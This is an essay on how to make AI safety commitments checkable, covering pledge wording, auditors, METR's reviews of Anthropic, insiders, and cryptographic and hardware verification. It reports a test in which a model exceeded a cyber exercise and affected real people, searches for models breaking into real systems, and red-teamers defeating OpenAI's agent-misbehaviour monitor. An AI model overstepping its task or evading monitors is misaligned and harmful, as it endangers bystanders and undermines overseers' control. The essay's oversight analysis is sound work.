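Many engineers would happily sign the sentence "I will only work on beneficial AI". Here is how an invented engineer, Ines Varga, might rewrite it:

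| Original | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | Outsiders cannot tell who is promising. | "I, Ines Varga, a machine-learning engineer in Leeds," |
| "will" | The promise has no beginning or end. | "from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029, will not" |
| "only work on" | This might include unpaid projects or owning shares. | "take or stay in a paid job" |
| "beneficial AI" | Nearly all developers think their AI is beneficial. | "at any company that trains general-purpose AI models and has not published a safety framework." |
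| No evidence | Readers would have to search for her employment history. | "Each January I will publish a list of everyone who paid me for work in the past year." |
| No checker | She could leave an employer off the list. | "My accountant, Tom Reyes, will compare it with my tax records and publish the result." |
| No rule on silence | She could simply stop publishing the list. | "If either is missing on 31 January, I have broken this promise." |
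| No rule for amendments | She could change the promise when a tempting offer arrived. | "Any change will take effect a year after I announce it." |
| No consequence | Breaking the promise would cost her little. | "If I break it, I will give three months' pay to charity." |

Varga's promise concerns her employer rather than her projects, because a confidentiality agreement might prevent her from describing her work. This means she could keep her promise while building something harmful at a company with a framework. She might also have to turn down useful work at a company without one. Someone who cares more about weapons or surveillance would choose another condition, but it should still depend on something other people can see.

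### An online community's pledge

"We support safe AI" is weaker still. "We" could mean anyone with an account, "support" does not require any act, and members may have very different ideas of "safe". Suppose that Lowmoor, an invented group of volunteers who release open-weight models, has set up a foundation to run its website. It could promise this:

1. "'We' means the Lowmoor Foundation, which controls our website. This promise does not cover members' own projects."
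2. "From 1 March 2027, we will not publish the weights of any model that scores above 20 per cent on the Marlow test after testers have tried to remove its safeguards."
3. "We will publish the score and test record with each model, and a list of our releases every January."
4. "The Ashby Institute will choose two of our models each year, repeat the test and publish its ruling."
5. "A missing score or list counts as a breach."
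6. "A change to this promise needs 60 days' notice and a two-thirds majority of members who joined at least six months earlier."
7. "After a breach, we will not publish another model for six months."

The foundation can make this promise because it controls the website. The exception for members' own projects leaves a gap, since a volunteer could publish a dangerous model elsewhere. But Lowmoor has no power to keep a promise made on behalf of all its members.

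The testers have to try to remove the safeguards because, as Karnofsky points out, anyone who has a model's weights can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The penalty in line 7 may discourage further breaches, but Lowmoor cannot get the weights back once people have downloaded them. The six-month rule in line 6 stops people from joining just to vote the promise away.

### The accord's promise to hire an auditor

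Under the September 2026 accord, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the words quoted by the Free Press Journal. The deadlines that the White House published in December, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, make this promise easier to check. Each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. "Hire" is a clearer act than "partner with", and the list names all six companies. Much else remains open:

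| Point | What the companies have promised | Wording that would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The auditor is to be "independent", with no definition. | "The auditor did not design or advise on our controls and earns less than 5 per cent of its revenue from us. We will publish all other business between us." |
| Competence | Nothing | "The team will include people experienced in testing AI models and people experienced in auditing companies." |
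| Scope | The company's controls, monitoring and detection | "The audit will cover every model we train, including those we use only internally, and will assess whether the controls are adequate." |
| Access | Nothing | "The auditor may test the models, read our test records and interview staff without managers present." |
| Finishing date | Nothing | "The auditor will finish its first report by 30 June 2027, and another each year." |
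| Publication | The auditor reports to a committee of the board. | "The auditor will publish its report within 30 days. If we remove secrets, it will state whether they affect its conclusions." |
| Silence | Nothing | "If no report is public by 31 July 2027, we have broken this promise." |
| Amendments | Nothing | "We will publish any change 90 days ahead, and it will not affect an audit already under way." |
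| Consequence | Nothing | "Until the report is public, we will not release a more capable model." |

With these gaps, a company could keep its word while doing very little. It could meet the deadline by hiring, on 31 December, the firm that designed its controls. The contract could cover a single control on one old model, give the firm access only to documents, and set no date for a report.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of much the same outcome. The accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how companies should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Customers might also mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter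 requirements, but anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the two-page accord.

Another difficulty is that the companies have to hire auditors by the end of December but do not need minimum standards for their controls until the end of January. An auditor could therefore sign a contract before knowing the standards it will audit against. This would do little harm if the contract covered whatever standards the company later adopted, but a contract limited to the controls that exist in December could leave out the most important ones.

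Auditors' access to the models may be the hardest gap to close. Duball reported that, after the signing, President Trump told reporters it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The models' complexity is a good reason for a contract to specify what an auditor may see and test. If it doesn't, the company can refuse a request without breaking any promise.

The suggested wording would not suit every company. Desai points out that smaller developers could not afford expensive assessments, and argues that requirements should match the risk. The 5 per cent limit might also exclude a small specialist firm that knows more about AI than the large accountancy firms. A company could allow for this by publishing the share of the specialist's revenue that it provides and having a second firm review the specialist's work.

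### What checkable wording can miss

People who draft checkable promises may choose what is easy to count over what matters. Counting tests is much easier than judging their quality. Anthropic's original three-month testing rule was checkable, but it led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. If an employer rewards the part of a job that it can measure, workers may neglect the rest, so it is sometimes better not to offer the reward. Suppose that five of Tarn's ten safety researchers run a standard set of tests and the other five look for dangers that nobody has thought of. Tarn then promises to run the tests every month, which takes nine people. To keep the promise, it must either hire more staff or leave only one researcher to look for unknown dangers.

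A company may also do only the minimum that its commitment requires. If Tarn promises not to release any model that scores above 20 per cent on the Marlow test, it may train a model to score 19 and do nothing more to reduce the danger. Wang and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they scored companies with yes-or-no questions, which they conceded were "potentially reductive". A company with a barely adequate programme could earn the same point as one with a thorough programme.

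One reply is that a commitment can include both a vague aim and a checkable minimum. Tarn could write: "We will try to prevent our models from helping anyone to make a biological weapon. At a minimum, we will not release any model that scores above 20 per cent on the Marlow test." If outsiders then showed that a model scoring 19 per cent could coach a novice, Tarn would not have broken the minimum, but its critics could cite the aim and demand a lower limit. If Tarn had committed only to the minimum, it could answer that it had done all it promised. The minimum is still needed because Tarn could dispute that it had fallen short of the aim.

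This reply deals better with bad faith than with limited resources. The aim gives critics something to appeal to, but it does not give Tarn more researchers, and managers will still prioritise the work that has a deadline. Tarn may also advertise its perfect record on the minimum as proof that it is achieving the aim. Customers who see "all commitments met" are unlikely to ask how demanding the commitments were.

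Better minimums can reduce these problems. Tarn could let the Ashby Institute add tests that Tarn has not seen, which would make it harder to train a model just to pass. It could also make a checkable promise that doesn't involve a number, such as releasing a model only after three named researchers, whom Tarn cannot dismiss, have read its argument that the model is safe and found it convincing. The researchers could consider dangers that no test measures, and they would publish their conclusion so that anyone could check whether Tarn had waited for their approval. But outsiders would still have to rely on the researchers' judgement about whether the model was safe.

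## Checking by auditors, evaluators and insiders

Anyone checking a commitment needs evidence that the person or organisation who made it may prefer to keep private. The quality of the check depends mainly on what they let the checker see, how much the checker may publish and who pays for the work.

### The steps of a check

In the invented pledge by Tarn AI, the Ashby Institute has to rule on whether Tarn released any model that scores above 20 per cent on the Marlow test of biological-weapons knowledge. It might proceed like this:

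1. Work out what must be true if Tarn kept its promise. Every model on sale must have a test record with a score of 20 per cent or less, and the model Tarn tested must be the one it sells.
2. Ask Tarn for a list of all its releases, and compare it with sources Tarn does not control, such as customers' own records.
3. Choose some of the models, read their test records and repeat the tests.
4. Interview the staff who ran the original tests, and ask Tarn to explain any discrepancy.
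5. Let Tarn correct factual errors, then publish a ruling that states what the institute was unable to see.

The check is more likely to find a skipped test if the institute chooses the models than if Tarn does. Suppose Tarn released 40 models and updates in a year and skipped the test for four of them. If the institute picks ten at random, it has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the four, but if Tarn picks the ten, the chance is close to zero.

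### From public reports to a desk inside the company

| Access | What the checker works from | What it can establish | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Whatever the company chose to publish | Whether the company published what it promised | Anything the company kept to itself |
| Testing a model | The model, often for a short time before release | What the model can do and how it behaves in tests | How the company uses the model, and later changes to it |
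| Confidential documents and interviews | Unredacted reports and answers from staff | Whether private evidence supports the public claims | Evidence that nobody mentions |
| A place inside the company | Internal data, tools and colleagues | Whether staff follow the rules in practice | Anything staff deliberately hide |

The studies of the White House and Seoul commitments relied on public reports, which seldom showed whether a company had broken a promise or kept it without disclosing the evidence. Testing a model gives evaluators evidence beyond what the company has written. METR, for example, published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September.

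A government tester can also publish bad news itself. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. The model also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. The result therefore gave evidence about the model's behaviour, but it did not show whether Anthropic had kept any particular promise.

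Documents and interviews reveal more about the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could see what the public version left out. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the four could redact material or withdraw partway through, so a company that expected a bad result could have left before publication.

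Outsiders can also test a company's safeguards by attacking them. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own AI agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several.

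The closest access so far began in the autumn of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

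Preparing evidence for an outsider can expose a problem before the outsider has read any of it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests for cases where a model had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

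### Levels of assurance

Two companies can both announce that they have "passed an external audit" even if one auditor spent a week reading documents and the other spent a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit was. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. At higher levels, auditors get more access, examine the organisation as well as its models, and rely less on the company's own claims. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

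Tarn's promise can illustrate how the levels might differ in practice:

| Level | What the Ashby Institute might do | How Tarn might still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Run the Marlow test on a model that Tarn supplies | Supply a safer model than the one it sells |
| AAL-2 | Also read Tarn's internal test records and interview staff | Leave a bad result out of the records |
| AAL-3 | Also take its own samples from Tarn's systems throughout the year | Train a model on computers the institute does not know about |
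| AAL-4 | Also search for hidden computers and forged records | Only by defeating checks designed to catch deliberate fraud |

An honest company might pass at all four levels, but a pass at AAL-1 would do little to distinguish it from a dishonest one. The higher levels are much more expensive and expose more secrets, so it would make little sense to demand AAL-4 for a promise to publish a report by a certain date.

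### Who pays the checker

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Some plants kept hiring their own pollution auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited responded by polluting less.

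AI companies could copy the central fund by paying into a pool and having someone else choose the auditors and pay them from it. The September 2026 accord requires six companies to hire auditors by the end of December, but lets each company choose its own.

METR avoids fees and took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models), as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to lose any one company's tokens, but it could not easily replace the access that company provides.

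Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR, and that the two organisations were too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also work. Financial auditors with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

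Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published two reviews that embarrassed Anthropic in some respects. Those reviews are evidence that friendship had not silenced METR, but they do not answer the point about authority. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but equity is only one possible conflict of interest. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership with the company in December 2025 to help corporate clients adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

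### A conclusion accepted without the proof

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports arguing that the risks from its models are low. The longest argument in its August *Risk Report* (2026) is about misalignment, the danger that models will pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment.

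In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

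Their agreement therefore applies only to models of about that capability. It gives little reassurance about the next model, even if Anthropic trains and guards it in the same way.

The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a company would rate its risk "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and 70 per cent of the time when it is high. A "low" rating would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk, even if it were correct.

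An earlier review, from May 2026, followed the same pattern. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in the staff survey behind this claim. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed only because of further evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

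A company may promise not to release a model until it has shown that the risk is low. If it then releases the model on poor evidence, it has broken that promise, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication review. Readers can therefore trust that this review reached them intact. But a company's power to veto reviews casts doubt on a series of them, because readers would not normally hear about the ones it had blocked. If a company commissioned ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and blocked three of the critical ones, the public would see six favourable reviews out of seven.

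Anthropic had, however, removed some examples from the public version of its own report. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not describe the examples to readers, but they could report this conclusion.

### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

METR had far better access for its next review, which aimed to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

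METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

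Part of the evidence is public. On an index that combines many tests, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can argue about which figure is best.

They cannot do the same with the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable aim for a company that thinks AI is advancing too fast, but a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a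 table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different figure from the same data. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, which was based on a single report, but redacted a great deal from the November one. Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but readers could check a smaller share of it.

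Even so, METR found that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI had sped up its research, which nobody outside could have known. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

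The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, which was below two, but it left out how close to two the estimate was and how unsure the company was. This mattered because Anthropic had promised to treat a large acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

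Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. In the terms it announced in October for evaluators working inside the company, it gave up its veto and limited redactions to categories set in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But EconoTimes points out that Anthropic decides whether information belongs in one of the categories.

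Other parties could read the material withheld from the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted that this meant redactions, but urged Congress to subpoena the full report. A second evaluator with its own experts and the same unredacted evidence could also test METR's interpretation without making any secrets public.

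Ajeya Cotra of METR has a more basic doubt about all such checks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra thinks outside investigators should put more effort into producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safeguards that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and readers could tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. This objection applies less to commitments that specify an act and a date, because an auditor can check those without settling how dangerous AI is.

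### Whether companies act on the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined what happened after outsiders found problems. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. The researchers picked out 211 that concerned an identifiable model or developer and revealed what might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

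Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly described it and attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent.

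The true share that companies ignored is probably lower. A company might fix a flaw without announcing it, to avoid alerting attackers, or announce the fix without crediting whoever found the flaw. If companies had dealt with half of the 154 in these ways, they would have responded to about 57 per cent of the findings instead of 14. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth, so an evaluator who reports a serious flaw usually cannot show that the report made any difference.

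Governments did little to fill the gap. The study documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. The researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. A commitment could include a small version of this: "Within 60 days of receiving a finding, we will publish what we changed, or explain why we changed nothing." The company could delay publishing the details of a security flaw until it had fixed the flaw.

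### Proposals for a standards body and mandatory evaluators

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test advanced models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release. FINRA is a private organisation, but most American brokers that deal with the public have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body that companies could ignore or leave would have much less influence over them.

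The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Dario Amodei asked every frontier developer to accept such evaluators voluntarily, and Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence. A legal requirement would address part of Gyges's criticism, because a company could no longer send evaluators away when their findings became inconvenient.

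Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Companies would also worry about revealing their methods to competitors.

All these proposals concern finding problems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen listed included standards of measurement, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The Belfer Center's findings support this warning. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a regulator can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its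 findings.

### What insiders can add

Staff can reveal things that no document records. A company's files might show that it completed every safety test before a release, while the people who ran the tests know that managers gave them two days for work that needed two weeks. The reported shortfall in computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team became known through staff.

An employee usually sees only part of the company, and may have a grudge or misunderstand what other teams are doing. A member of the Superalignment team would have known how many chips the team received, but perhaps not how many OpenAI was using for safety elsewhere. An auditor can interview staff in private and then request records to check what they said.

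The absence of complaints is also evidence, but only if people are free to speak. Suppose 20 employees would know if Tarn broke a certain promise, and each would independently have a 10 per cent chance of saying so in public. The chance that at least one would speak is about 88 per cent, so silence would be fairly good evidence that Tarn had kept its word. If legal threats reduced each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one would speak would fall to about 18 per cent, and silence would be very weak evidence.

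OpenAI's exit agreements showed how a company can silence former staff. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at the company, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former staff from them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

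These cases came to light because someone was willing to risk a great deal of money. A company could remove the need to take that risk by publishing its standard employment and exit agreements. It could also promise that no agreement stops staff from telling the auditor, a regulator or the public that the company has broken a safety commitment, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

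California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and send those who use it monthly updates on the company's response. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a problem by chance might have to rely on more general laws.

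Whistleblower laws also tend to protect reports of danger or lawbreaking, and breaking a voluntary promise may involve neither. California law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so someone who revealed that one of them had not done so would have a good case there. They might have no case if the company had ignored only the September 2026 accord.

### Checking an individual or a community

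Individuals and online communities rarely need a professional auditor, because ordinary records can answer many of the same questions:

| Promise | Evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Not to work for certain companies | Tax records, or confirmation from employers | Unpaid work, and what the person did in an approved job |
| To give away a share of income | Receipts from charities, compared with tax returns | Whether an intermediary has passed the money on |
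| Not to publish certain models or code | A public code repository with its full history | Private copies, and releases under another name |

People choose what to include in an online profile, as companies do in a public report. Tax records are better evidence of paid work because an employer or client often reports the same payments separately. If Ines Varga, the invented engineer who promised to avoid developers without a safety framework, worked for one and left it off her published list, her accountant could find the payments in her tax records. The accountant would not find an unpaid weekend project there.

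A charity can confirm a donation independently of the donor. Large gifts are harder to follow if they pass through an intermediary. American private foundations must publish the grants they make, so anyone can see whether a founder's money has left the foundation. Donor-advised funds also publish their grants, but need not show which donor's account each one came from.

A community that builds software in public is unusually easy to check. Repositories on sites such as GitHub record each change, and anyone who has kept a copy can notice if the owners later rewrite the history. The Ashby Institute could check Lowmoor, the invented group that promised not to publish high-scoring models, by downloading every model on Lowmoor's website and testing them without asking permission. It would need help from the community's insiders, its volunteers, to learn whether a member had shared a more dangerous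 model in a private chat. Volunteers can usually speak more freely than employees because they don't risk losing a salary, although they may lose friends.

Close checks on individuals can invade their privacy, and most people would reasonably refuse to publish their tax returns to prove they had kept a pledge. Varga's accountant, Tom Reyes, can read her returns and publish only whether she kept hers. But she pays him, so readers have the same reason for caution as with an audit that a company has paid for.

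## Checking with cryptography and hardware

Readers of an auditor's report have to trust the auditor. For some promises, the person or organisation making the promise can instead publish evidence that anyone can check with a computer, while keeping the underlying document or model secret. The simplest methods need almost no computing power. The most ambitious can prove how a large AI model answered a question, but generating the proof takes far more computing power than generating the answer.

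### Sealing a text with a hash

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. One widely used function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. Its fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a tiny change to the file is obvious. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Suppose the invented company Tarn AI wants to fix its danger threshold before it tests a new model, so that nobody can accuse it of moving the limit afterwards. It does not want to publish the threshold yet, because rivals might guess how capable it expects the model to be. It could proceed like this:

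1. Tarn writes "We will not release this model if it scores above 20 per cent on the Marlow test" and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of the sentence and the number together, and publishes the 64 characters.
3. After the test, it publishes the sentence and the random number.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the one Tarn published.

Cryptographers call this a commitment scheme. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), it must be "hiding", meaning that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the text, and "binding", meaning that Tarn cannot later produce a different text with the same fingerprint. The random number is needed for hiding, because without it a rival who guessed the wording could compute the fingerprint for every limit from 0 to 100 per cent and see which one matched.

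A match proves that Tarn had written the sentence by the time it published the fingerprint, but not that it had written only one. Tarn could seal ten sentences with limits from 10 to 100 per cent, wait for the score and, if it was 55, open only the one with a limit of 60. To prevent this, Tarn should keep a single public list of its sealed promises, with a subject and an opening date for each, and count a failure to open one as a breach.

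### Showing who signed and when

A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed an exact text. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software makes the signature from the private key and the text's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. Someone still has to vouch for whose key it is, as Debian's members do for new applicants. The owner of a pseudonymous account can sign a series of promises with one key to show that the same keyholder made them all, without revealing a name.

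To get a timestamp, the signer sends the hash to a service that adds the time and signs both. A dishonest service could backdate the record, so some services also publish hashes somewhere the service cannot alter them. From 1995, the company Surety printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*. A timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain date, though the text may be older.

These tools could help an individual whose motives are in doubt. When Jeff Dean left Google, outsiders could not tell whether the 2018 weapons pledge was a reason. Suppose an engineer decides in 2027 to resign if her employer sells AI for weapons, but is afraid to say so. She could publish a signed and timestamped fingerprint of her promise. If she resigned in 2029, she could reveal the promise and prove that she had set the condition two years earlier. But if she stayed despite such a sale, she could keep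 the promise secret, so she should also give a copy to someone who will publish it on a set date.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Tarn can hash a model's weights as easily as a sentence and publish the resulting fingerprint. The Ashby Institute can then confirm that it tested that exact file. But customers see only the model's answers, so they cannot tell whether the same file produced them.

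Some processors can run a program in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed-off area whose memory the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test a model without either side having to show the other its secrets:

1. The processor loads an approved program, hashes it and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
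2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the approved program.
3. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can open them.
4. The program runs the test. The processor signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test, and the record goes into a public log.
5. Customers later use the model inside another sealed area, which loads it only if its hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed record.

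Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run an uncompressed version on an unprotected AI chip. The difference arose mainly because the sealed area ran on general-purpose processors. They expect that AI chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

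Everyone involved must trust the manufacturer. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the manufacturer's master keys and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. Another weakness is that the developer usually controls the building where the chips are. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

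Attestation establishes only which program ran, so someone also has to read the program to check that the test is meaningful. If the approved test contained only easy questions unrelated to safety, the hardware would still certify the meaningless result.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), a citizen proves that their income is below the $30,000 limit for a benefit, without disclosing the income itself. An AI developer could similarly prove that the weights with a published fingerprint produce a particular score on a given set of questions.

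The proof relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. A model produces an answer through billions of additions and multiplications. The developer records all the intermediate values, commits to the record, and encodes it as polynomials, two of which are identical only if every step was correct. The checker compares these two at a random point. If *d* is a million and there are 10^37 points to choose from, a false record has at most a one in 10^31 chance of passing. Further techniques disguise the values the developer reveals, so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

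A proven test score can mislead if the developer knew the questions in advance and prepared the model for them. Luck and colleagues showed that a model could provably score over 99 per cent on a known test but under 30 per cent on fresh questions of the same kind. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prevent this by having the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test. The developer then runs the model and proves the result.

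Proofs now cover much larger models than they did recently. *FairZK* (2025) presented a proof that a model with 47 million parameters was fair, which took 343 seconds, as the first at that scale. Three systems from October and November 2026 go much further:

| System | Largest model | What it proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | How well the model predicts 512 tokens of the auditor's text | 131 seconds |
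| Sable | 32 billion | That the model produced every token of a reply | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 6.4 cents |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | By default, the model's next token after a given text | 71 to 93 times the normal processing time |

Liang and colleagues measured separate parts of the calculation on synthetic data and added up the results to get their figure. If every question took as long, proving the result of a 1,000-question test would take one chip about 36 hours. That is practical before a major release, but not after every small update.

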